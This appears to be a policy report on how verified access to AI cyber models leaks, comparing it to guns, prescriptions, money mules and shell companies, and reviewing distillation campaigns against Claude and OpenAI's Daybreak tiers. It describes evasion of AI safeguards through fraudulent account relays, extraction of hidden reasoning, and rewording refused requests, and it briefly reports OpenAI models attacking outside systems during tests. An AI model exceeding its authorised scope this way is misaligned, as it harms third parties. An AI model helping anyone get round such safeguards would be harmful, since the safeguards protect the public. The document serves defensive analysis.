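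Monitoring may also help indirectly. A doctor who has to check the patient's prescription record may prescribe ten tablets instead of thirty, which leaves fewer to share even if the doctor never identifies anyone who diverts them.

Someone who loses a supply of prescription painkillers may turn to something worse, such as heroin or illegally made fentanyl, whose strength the buyer cannot know. A study that counted only prescription painkillers would make this switch look like a success. To judge a compulsory monitoring law fairly, researchers have to count misuse and overdoses from all opioids before and after the law, and compare the state with others that did not change their rules.

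A doctor can't recover tablets that a patient has given away. The doctor can stop the next prescription, but that also takes the medicine away from a patient who may still be in pain. The main protection against repeated sharing is that the tablets run out. A patient who gives away 20 tablets has to get more before sharing again, whereas a vetted security tester can share a login to an AI model every day and still have it.

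### Money mules

A money mule lets someone else move money through their bank account. RUSI's *Following the Fraud* describes the usual use of mules in Britain, in which a fraudster tricks a victim into paying what looks like a genuine payee and the money often goes to a mule's account that the fraudster controls. This is the closest match to lending or selling an AI login, because the mule passed the bank's identity check honestly and then handed over the account.

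Banks and other firms that belong to Cifas, a British non-profit, recorded more than 444,000 cases in its National Fraud Database in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). More than 22,000 were money mule cases, which Cifas had begun to record as a separate category, as Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025* explains.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% from a year earlier. That implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and more than 14,000 in the second. If the two counts use the same definition, cases then fell slightly in the first half of 2026. The 69% rise may be mostly because firms took some months to start using the new category.

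Britain has about 55 million adults, so 22,000 mule cases a year is a diversion rate of about 0.04%. Members also recorded more than 106,000 cases of customers misusing their own accounts in 2025, according to Professional Security's *Fraud figures*. Some of these may involve mules too, and counting all of them would raise the rate to about 0.2%. Both rates cover only accounts that a firm detected and reported, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

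People under 30 made up 57% of the mule cases in the first half of 2026, and people under 21 made up 17%. This group includes students who need money and may not realise that lending an account is a crime. Verified security testers are older on average and have careers to protect, so I expect a smaller share of them to sell their access.

Banks catch money mules partly by watching how an account behaves. For example, a student's account that normally receives wages and pays for groceries may suddenly take in £4,000 and send it abroad within the hour. In November 2023 the British financial regulator, the FCA, told payment firms to strengthen their checks on new customers and their monitoring of transactions. The FCA's *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database* returns to the subject. An AI company can look for similar changes, such as a login that starts being used around the clock or in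 a new language.

Banks also learn of misuse from its victims, a source that AI companies mostly lack. A fraud victim knows which account received the money and can report it the same day. The victim of a hack carried out with a model's help does not know which model the attacker used, let alone which account. The model's provider has the logs, but usually nobody outside the company can tell it which ones to check.

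Closing a money mule's account stops further payments through it and may save any money still there. The fraudster then needs another mule, and the first may have trouble opening a new account because firms that use the shared fraud database can see the earlier case. AI companies do not appear to have a comparable register, so a user whom one company bans for lending a verified login could apply to another with a clean record. But a register would spread any company's mistakes to all the others, and would need a way for people to appeal.

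### Anonymous companies by email

Straw buyers, patients and mules all divert something after a check, but a check can also fail because the business responsible doesn't carry it out. Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured this in the trade in shell companies, which have no real operations but can own assets and hold bank accounts. A provider can set one up within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Under international rules against money laundering, the authorities must be able to find the real owner, so in practice the provider has to collect proof of identity.

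In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked the provider to set up a company, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents were needed. The researchers varied the sender at random. Control senders came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand. Other senders either came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or came from countries that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

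Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Most emails got no reply, however. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), which recounts the same experiment, lists 616 offers without identification among 7,146 emails, or about 9%. The two papers give different totals for the emails. At the 9% rate, a criminal would have to send 11 or 12 emails on average to get one offer of an anonymous company.

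The firms that did not reply were probably not politely refusing a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers wrote to them again with a harmless question that did not mention taxes or confidentiality, and most ignored that too.

The random assignment shows how much attention providers paid to risk. These are the results outside the separate US sample:

| Sender | Emails | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
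|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Providers were about as willing to sell an anonymous company to someone who looked corrupt as to the control sender. They were more careful with possible terrorists, but 23 still offered a company without asking for identification. One provider told such a customer that anonymity would cost an extra $25.

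Providers asked for certified documents less often when the customer offered to pay extra. The researchers stress this finding, and Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) repeat it in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*. But the offer did not make an anonymous company easier to get. Only 6.0% of the emails offering extra money produced one, against 8.7% of the control emails, and that gap could easily be chance. The offer seems to have led some providers to check less strictly or not reply, without persuading more of them to drop the check.

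Reminding providers of the rules made no significant difference, but regulating the providers themselves probably did, since several countries that regulate them had nearly perfect records. A customer would have needed more than 25 emails to get an anonymous company from an offshore centre, but about ten to get one from a rich OECD country. In the US sample, 41.5% of the providers that replied asked for no identification.

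Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two samples contain different providers, and the researchers call the comparison tentative. Still, a large improvement should have been visible, and the results show no sign of one.

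In a companion experiment, the researchers asked banks for accounts. It covered thousands of banks and other intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Again, the banks responded little to either risk or reward. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that this is because organisations fall into routines. A clerk who follows the same script for everyone will not notice when one applicant is far more suspicious than the last.

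### What the shell companies mean for business checks

The experiment is relevant to verified access to AI because the providers ask organisations for their registration details. A registration shows that somebody filed the papers, but it may not show who owns the company, or even that the owner exists. When Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022, the British company register listed owners without requiring proof, and its entries included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain began to require identity checks for company directors and owners in November 2025.

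Anthropic requires a small security firm to have been registered for at least a year. This rule would delay a criminal who orders a new company from a provider, but not one who buys an old, unused company. The other evidence, such as certified testers and a client reference, is harder to order by email and probably does more to keep criminals out.

The 9% figure does not carry over to AI because it comes from thousands of independent sellers, and a criminal needs to find only one that is careless. If each email has an 8.7% chance of success, 25 emails give a 90% chance of getting at least one anonymous company. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own checks, so an applicant whom both reject has nowhere else to apply for the same model. But if they let hundreds of resellers or cloud partners approve verified users, the leak would depend on the worst partner instead of the average one.

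An AI company could use the same method by hiring outsiders to apply with invented security firms and counting how many its staff approve. If five of 100 false applications got through, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. The company can't get this figure from its records of caught offenders. Since it would be testing its own process, it would avoid the main ethical difficulty of the academic experiments, which deceived businesses without their consent. It would still need a lawful way to handle false documents.

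### Serial numbers, empty bottles and logs

The rough diversion rates differ by a factor of 100 to 200 between guns and painkillers, and the four kinds of access differ in what the holder gives up and what an investigator can follow:

| | Gun | Painkillers | Bank account | Verified AI login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough diversion rate per year | 0.03% of guns | 3–6% of users | 0.04–0.2% of adults, detected cases only | Unknown |
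| What the holder gives up | The gun | The tablets | Control of the account | Nothing, until a ban |
| People one diversion can serve at once | One | A few | Usually one group of fraudsters | Possibly hundreds, through a relay |
| Trail from the harm to the holder | Serial number | Usually none | The victim's payment record | None, unless the provider finds it in its logs |
| What revocation recovers | Nothing, until police find the gun | Nothing | The account and any money left in it | All further use, but no saved results |

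In an AI programme with 5,000 verified users, the rate for guns would mean one or two diverted logins a year, and the highest rate for painkillers would mean about 300. The right figure depends on whether verified users behave more like holders of guns, prescriptions or bank accounts. A tester who lends a login to a colleague loses nothing and may see it as a favour, as people do when they share pills. Selling a login to a stranger is more like making a straw purchase or acting as a money mule, which most people know to be wrong. Lending is therefore likely to be much more common than selling, although a sold login may reach far more people.

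A gun's serial number is recorded when the gun is sold and not again until the police find it, whereas an AI provider logs every request that someone makes with a borrowed login. If two people use one login, the log may show them working at the same hour from different cities. The log is less useful when they work for the same firm, share a network and ask similar questions, which is also when people are most likely to lend their logins.

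A provider could use random selfie checks to find out whether its rate of lent logins is near the rate for painkillers. If 3% of its logins were being used by someone else, and the owners could not step in to pass the check, checking 100 users would have a 95% chance of finding at least one lent login. If the share were 0.04%, as for detected mules, the provider would need to check about 7,500 users for the same chance, more than the 5,000 in the whole programme.

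## Outputs passed on by vetted users

When a provider closes a verified account, the user loses access to the model but keeps its outputs, such as a report on a client's weak points, a working exploit, or a dataset of answers. The user also keeps any model trained on that dataset.

Some of these outputs stay harmful longer than others. A report on one company's network goes out of date when the company fixes the flaws, and an exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch. But people can train any number of models on a dataset, and they can keep using a published model's weights indefinitely.

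No vetted AI user is publicly known to have passed on an exploit. In the closest cases, Chinese developers copied Claude through fraudulent accounts, a gun designer published his own design, and someone stole an exploit from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. They reached Claude through relays, including a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

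For this kind of copying, called distillation, the most valuable replies include the reasoning behind the answer. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, producing scores that can be used to reward or penalise another model during training.

Each request could look harmless, since many customers ask for help with data analysis or code. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition. It used network addresses and details attached to the requests to attribute them to the three firms. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

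Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data. After Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### What the bans stopped

Anthropic did not estimate how many exchanges its bans prevented, and it acknowledged that new accounts replaced the banned ones. The developers kept the 16 million or more exchanges they had already made, and the bans would not have weakened any model trained on them.

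Traffic was much higher by summer, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. The table compares the two reports:

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
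| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in February. Part of the rise may come from better detection, and the later counts include requests from ordinary DeepSeek and Moonshot customers, some of which the two companies had secretly forwarded to Claude, returning its answers as their own. Even so, the figures show no sign that the February bans had a lasting effect.

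Alibaba's case shows how little one round of bans can do. Its operators used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one, they quickly moved their traffic to the other. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic had told two US senators in a June letter that Alibaba's operators made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges either came after that period or had not yet been detected when Anthropic wrote the letter.

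Some developers obtained model outputs without needing accounts. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also found that MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company and sold access only to American models, which Anthropic took as a sign that MiniMax was collecting its customers' exchanges. Qian could not confirm that relays sell their logs, but if Anthropic is right about SenseTime, at least some intermediaries do.

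### Making the answers less useful to copy

Anthropic also changed Claude's answers, which now contain a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, starting a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic had restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts, added a classifier to block extraction, and begun capping repeat offenders' usage and charging them for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation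 attacks* gives a false-positive rate of under 0.1%.

Anthropic calls the evidence for the 90% to 99% cut early. The figure can cover only the distillers Anthropic detects, and it is a count of pieces of extracted reasoning, not whole exchanges. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and 15 million is close to the total for all three developers in February. Anthropic also says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a 90% cut might still leave enough to train a much better model.

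Summarising a model's reasoning works because most honest customers need only the answer. It would not work for a security tester who needs a working exploit, because the exploit itself is dangerous.

### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said very little. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to the state-run Global Times. Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters in October. The most detailed defence came from Tian Feng, formerly head of a research institute at SenseTime, who told the Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is common, since it distils its own models. It objects to unauthorised copying through fraudulent accounts, which Tian's point about common practice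 doesn't address.

Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for allegedly copying lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and one of the suits covers more than 20,000 songs. The suits are relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but not to whether the distillation happened.

The evidence is weaker for one of the American government's claims, made on 22 July by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts that Moonshot could have done this in the 15 days between Fable's 1 July release and the release of K3. But Fable 5 first came out in early June, and a developer can add distilled data late in training, so the timing alone does not rule it out.

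Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed out that nobody had published evidence for the US claims. Some evidence did come from outside government, when Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This fits distillation from some Claude model, but K3 could also have learned to do this from Claude conversations that other people had posted online. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic names Opus as the main model involved and does not mention Fable.

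The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) backs the White House on K3 but contains an error that should make readers careful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so either the list or the dates must be wrong.

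### What carries over to verified accounts

None of these accounts had passed a verified-access check. The distillers wanted large amounts of general coding and reasoning output, which ordinary accounts provide. But Anthropic said that fraudsters often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it tightened the checks on all three.

Zhipu's campaign most closely resembles the problem with verified tiers. While developing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and collected an American model's solutions to them. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but dropped it because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then used another company's top model to solve the exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers, because its staff thought both had weaker safeguards.

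A verified account would have removed some of the safeguards that turned Zhipu away from Fable, which makes such accounts valuable to a distiller even though few people have them. The Tribune reports that the US government's AI testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had seen and found that it could build complete exploits. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation, but banning Zhipu's accounts cannot remove the ability from downloaded copies.

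Restricting the most capable models appears to have worked better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. It can miss unauthorised use, as it did when outsiders used Mythos Preview in April, but a distillation campaign would need many more requests than a few hobbyists would make and would be easier to notice.

### The Liberator files

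In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the design files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that almost anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. Forbes reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days. The US State Department then ordered the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them counted as exporting weapons without a licence.

Wilson complied, but people had already copied the files to The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site whose users download from each other and so don't need the original website. Even if the government had persuaded 99% of downloaders to delete their files, about 1,000 copies would have remained, and any one of them could have supplied everyone else.

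The owner published the Liberator files, so this was not a leak from a vetted user, and the order came too late to test whether fast action could have contained them. The download count is weak evidence of how many guns people made. The Liberator fires one shot at a time, and when police in New South Wales tested two printed copies, one exploded.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and a 2018 settlement with the government would have let it publish its files again. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. He rejected the argument that the files were already available, reasoning that a copy on an obscure website is harder to find than one on a well-known website.

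Taking down an official copy can reduce casual use even when it recovers none of the copies already circulating, because a curious teenager is less likely to search a file-sharing network than to click on a link in the news. It does much less against someone who wants a specific exploit and is willing to look for it.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without anyone clicking anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, and nobody has publicly established how. The Washington Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, which would explain why Microsoft had a fix before the exploit became public.

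| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry, ransomware that uses it to spread by itself, begins | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a destructive attack that also uses it, begins | 105 |

The NSA could not recall the exploit, but its warning gave everyone a month to prepare. WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 34% of English hospital trusts, and that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

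A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Hospitals may put this off because a restart interrupts care, or because the maker of a scanner has not approved the new version. Some computers also ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and did not publicly patch until after WannaCry began.

Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the patch every 30 days. About 26% would still be vulnerable when WannaCry began, 59 days after the patch's release, and 9% when NotPetya began, on day 105. Real networks probably do worse later on, because some owners never install the patch.

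NotPetya could infect patched computers too. Once inside a network, it stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched machine could expose a company that had patched all the rest.

A security researcher stopped much of the first WannaCry outbreak by registering a web address he found in its code. The program checked that address before attacking and shut down if it got an answer. This was lucky, since attackers usually don't build in an off switch. Registering the address also didn't fix the flaw, which NotPetya used six weeks later.

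### Findings that testers are supposed to share

Security testers have to pass on much of what a model finds for them, because flaws they don't report don't get fixed. They usually tell the software's maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

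The delay before the patch protects users only while attackers don't know of the flaw. That becomes less likely as more people use capable models, since someone else could ask a similar model to examine the same program. The deadline also pressures a company that might otherwise never fix the flaw, but it could be too short for two volunteers who suddenly receive 40 reports.

Private reports can leak as well. Anthropic describes a criminal who appeared to collect reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find flaws, to learn about specific targets. He also claimed that companies he was extorting had paid him legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000.

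Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. A patch often adds a check that rejects dangerous input, so their program searched for input that the new version would reject and the old one would accept. It generated attacks on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes.

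Criminals who used Claude have raced to exploit newly patched flaws, according to Anthropic, and Mythos Preview could produce a working exploit overnight. If the share of vulnerable computers halves every 30 days, as in the model above, an attacker who can build an exploit from the patch in a day would find 98% of computers still vulnerable, while one who has to wait 30 days for the published details would find 50%. The extra delay therefore helps against less skilled attackers, but it becomes less useful as models make more attackers skilled.

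Open-source projects may also publish a fix in their public code before users can install it. If a developer publishes the fix on Monday and the new version comes out on Friday, attackers have four days before the ordinary update is available. Describing the fix vaguely may hide its importance, but it can also make users less likely to install it quickly.

### What providers can do before and after a leak

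| Remedy | Before a leak | After a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on outputs | Deter people who signed and have something to lose | Allow the provider to end access or sue the user, but not to recover the file |
| Marking outputs | Deters users who know about the marks | Can identify the source, if the mark survives |
| Limits on volume | Slow down the collection of a large dataset | Limit how much one login has already produced |
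| Withholding attack code | Means there is no finished exploit to pass on | Leaves the recipient with the work of building one |

Contract terms bind only the party that signed them. A provider can cut off a vetted firm that passes an exploit to a client, but it has no agreement with an employee of the client who then sells the exploit. Terms can still help prevent ordinary mistakes, because many testers would keep a file private if the rules clearly told them to.

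By marking outputs, a provider can tell which client's agreement was broken. Suppose a security report has ten sentences that can each appear in two wordings. That gives 1,024 possible versions, enough to send a different one to each of 1,000 clients. If one version appears on a forum, the provider can use its wording to identify the client it came from. Two clients who compare copies would notice the differences, though, and anyone could remove the marking by asking a model to rewrite the text.

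Nighthawk's maker used a hidden mark to identify the right customer. But exploits are harder to mark than large programs, because an exploit may be only a few dozen lines long and a model can rewrite it without changing what it does.

Watermarks can sometimes survive distillation. A statistical watermark is a slight bias in word choice that a detector can recognise. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) found traces of this bias in a model trained on watermarked text, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. Such traces could help test a suspicion like the one about Kimi K3, but finding them would not undo the training.

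Limits on volume should work much better in a verified tier than on ordinary accounts, where a relay can spread its requests across thousands of accounts and keep the volume on each one low. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Any cap low enough to catch this would have been too low for honest customers.

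A distiller with one verified login could not spread the work like that. With a cap of 500 exchanges a day, it would need 88 years to collect the 16 million exchanges from the February report. Ten logins could still collect 150,000 in a month, as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. The cap also would not stop someone who needs only one exploit.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen data less useful. This would be risky in a verified tier because a tester who scans thousands of files in a week can look like a distiller, and a slightly wrong repair could leave a hospital exposed without anyone noticing. Openly blocking the request would be safer because the tester could then complain.

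Withholding attack code is the most direct way to stop vetted users from passing it on. The model can still identify the faulty line, explain the danger and suggest a repair. However, some companies ignore a flaw until someone demonstrates an attack, and penetration testers often need to prove that one would work. A provider could give most vetted users only findings and repairs, and reserve working exploits for those whose job requires them.

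The protection from withholding exploit code depends on how hard the code is to write. In 2017, turning a description of a flaw into something like EternalBlue took rare skill. If people can now download a model that builds complete exploits, as the assessment of GLM-5.3 suggests, a detailed report may be almost as useful to an attacker as the exploit itself. Withholding the code then gives the software's owner some time to install the fix, perhaps only hours if the attacker already has such a model.

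## How OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their verified cyber programs

OpenAI already divides its vetted users this way. Since August 2026, most have had a model that helps find and repair flaws, and a smaller group has had one that also writes working exploits. During the year OpenAI also changed how vetted users log in and what they can connect to its models, and it clashed with some of them over what it could do with their data.

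### From a pilot to two levels

OpenAI started the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was partly for programmers whose work OpenAI's filters had wrongly flagged as an attack. OpenAI could move their accounts to another model, and joining the programme restored access, according to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*. Some early members may therefore have been ordinary programmers with no use for attack code.

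In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May it launched Daybreak, the name the programme now uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Far fewer customers had access to the most permissive model. In June only about 30 partner companies could use an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, CyberMaterial reported.

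The two levels came in August, with OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen ordinary customers' security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often each would respond to requests such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

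| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these figures, a stolen Blue login is hardly more useful than an ordinary one, but the test covers only the kind of request Blue was not designed for. Max Justicz, who runs technology at a robotics start-up and looks for security flaws as a hobby, used Blue to find a flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. According to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Justicz pointed the model at code where he had once found a bug, asked for others as bad or worse, and had this one in two hours. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but someone using a borrowed Blue login could have kept it secret.

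The Blue model can also write difficult exploits when it doesn't refuse. In another of OpenAI's tests, on turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 steps. The two levels therefore differ mostly in what the model refuses, and an outsider with a Blue login can keep rewording a refused request.

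OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). OpenAI used the model to find 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. A thief who used a large firm's account to find one such flaw might add too little to its bill for anyone to notice.

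OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak, a figure no more precise than the one it gave in April. It does not report Blue and Red participants separately, so outsiders cannot tell how many people hold the exemption that matters most.

Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and, since the summer, a particular kind of login. Justicz told Fernholz that he joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence. OpenAI also looks at signals applicants don't see, such as device health, so the check may have been stricter than it felt. But a licence shows who someone is, not whether they work in security. That openness let in a hobbyist who found a serious bug, but would also let in a forger or a paid stand-in with the same kind of document.

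### Passkeys and physical keys

The first change was OpenAI's requirement, in effect since 1 June, that individuals who use its most permissive cyber models turn on Advanced Account Security. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the setting replaces passwords with passkeys. With a passkey, the user's device holds a secret and uses it to sign a one-time challenge from the website. The device signs only for the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing a thief can use later.

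OpenAI also switched off account recovery by email and text message, because a thief who had taken over someone's email could use it to reset the login. Sessions end sooner, which gives attackers less time to use session tokens stolen by malware, and the account owner gets an alert at each login.

The June rule still allowed passkeys stored in software. Password managers often sync these across a person's devices through a cloud account, and some let the owner share them with other people. A thief who got into the cloud account could also have used the passkeys.

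OpenAI closed this gap by requiring every individual member to register at least one physical security key, whose secret never leaves the device. It announced the rule for 1 September, though its help page gave existing members until 1 October. OpenAI checks the key's model when the user registers it, and a passkey saved on a phone no longer counts. A remote thief now has to infect a computer where the owner is already logged in.

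The physical key is much less effective at stopping an owner who wants to share access. Members must set up two login methods, so that losing one doesn't lock them out, and both can be physical keys. An owner could mail one of the keys to a friend. The login alert would then go to the owner, who already knows about the login.

Mailing keys is slow, which makes it harder for a relay to collect hundreds of verified accounts. The delay would not stop a relay that needed only one account, because a single logged-in session can carry many customers' requests until it expires. An account owner who works for someone else doesn't have to mail a key at all. He can type the requests himself or let the buyer control his computer from abroad, as people who host computers for North Korean remote workers do.

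### Organisations and API keys

Organisations can meet an easier requirement by attesting that their single sign-on, the system staff use to log in to work software, resists phishing. OpenAI needed an alternative because employer-managed accounts cannot turn on Advanced Account Security.

OpenAI relies on the customer's own attestation about how its users log in, much as Anthropic relies on the customer's word about background checks. A firm could sign in good faith while a few old accounts still accept passwords. The attestation also doesn't cover API keys, which bypass the login.

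API keys also remained a gap for individuals after June. At the end of October, Infobae reported that OpenAI had emailed members to say individuals would lose API access to Blue on 20 November. Their keys would still work, but with the usual refusals. They could still use Blue by signing in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with their ChatGPT account.

If OpenAI carried this out as announced, a key that an individual leaks is now no more useful than an ordinary stolen key. But an individual who needs the API can move to a business account, where anyone holding the key still gets the exemption. A firm that runs a scanner every night has to store a key on a server where the scanner can read it, and anyone who breaks into that server can read it too.

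OpenAI has reduced this risk in smaller ways. A customer's default API project cannot have the exemption. An owner has to switch it on for a named project, so a key made in a hurry for a chatbot probably lacks it. An owner who discovers a leak can switch the exemption off, but the change may not take effect for about 15 minutes. Only GPT-6 Cyber is limited to listed IP addresses.

### Checks during high-risk requests

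None of these rules covers what a person does after getting access. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports from a press briefing that OpenAI added more frequent check-ins from the model to the company when someone asks for high-risk actions, along with extra identity requirements and monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself.

A check during the work could catch a thief, a borrower or a dishonest employee, because it doesn't depend on how they got the login. Johnson does not say whether a check-in holds the request until OpenAI approves it or only records it. If it only records the request, a reviewer who reads the record the next morning would be too late to stop someone who wanted a single exploit.

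Misuse is also hard to recognise among people who write attack code for a living, because a request doesn't show whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This was a response to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models attacked outside systems during tests. The training doesn't help when a user lies about the scope.

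### What customers sign

An organisation that applies also accepts extra terms attached to OpenAI's application form. It may give access only to its own staff who need it. It may not share logins or keys with anyone outside, or sell the access they provide, without OpenAI's written consent. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of unauthorised use or has good reason to suspect it.

The customer is responsible for everything done with its logins and keys. If someone breaks the terms using them and harms a third party, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund. Unlike an identity check, these terms give an employer a financial reason to watch its staff.

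The duty to report works only when somebody notices the problem, which took Trenchant 30 months and a call from the FBI. The duty may also discourage honesty, because a firm that reports a leaked key admits losing control of it and may face an unlimited bill. The firm could be tempted to cancel the key quietly instead. OpenAI would learn of more leaks if it promised leniency to customers who report within, say, 24 hours.

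The terms contain no clause about outputs. If a tester uses the model to write an exploit and gives that exploit to a client, the firm has not clearly shared its access. OpenAI's ban on helping with abuse would cover giving an exploit to a criminal, but the agreement does not cover a client who receives one legitimately and stores it carelessly.

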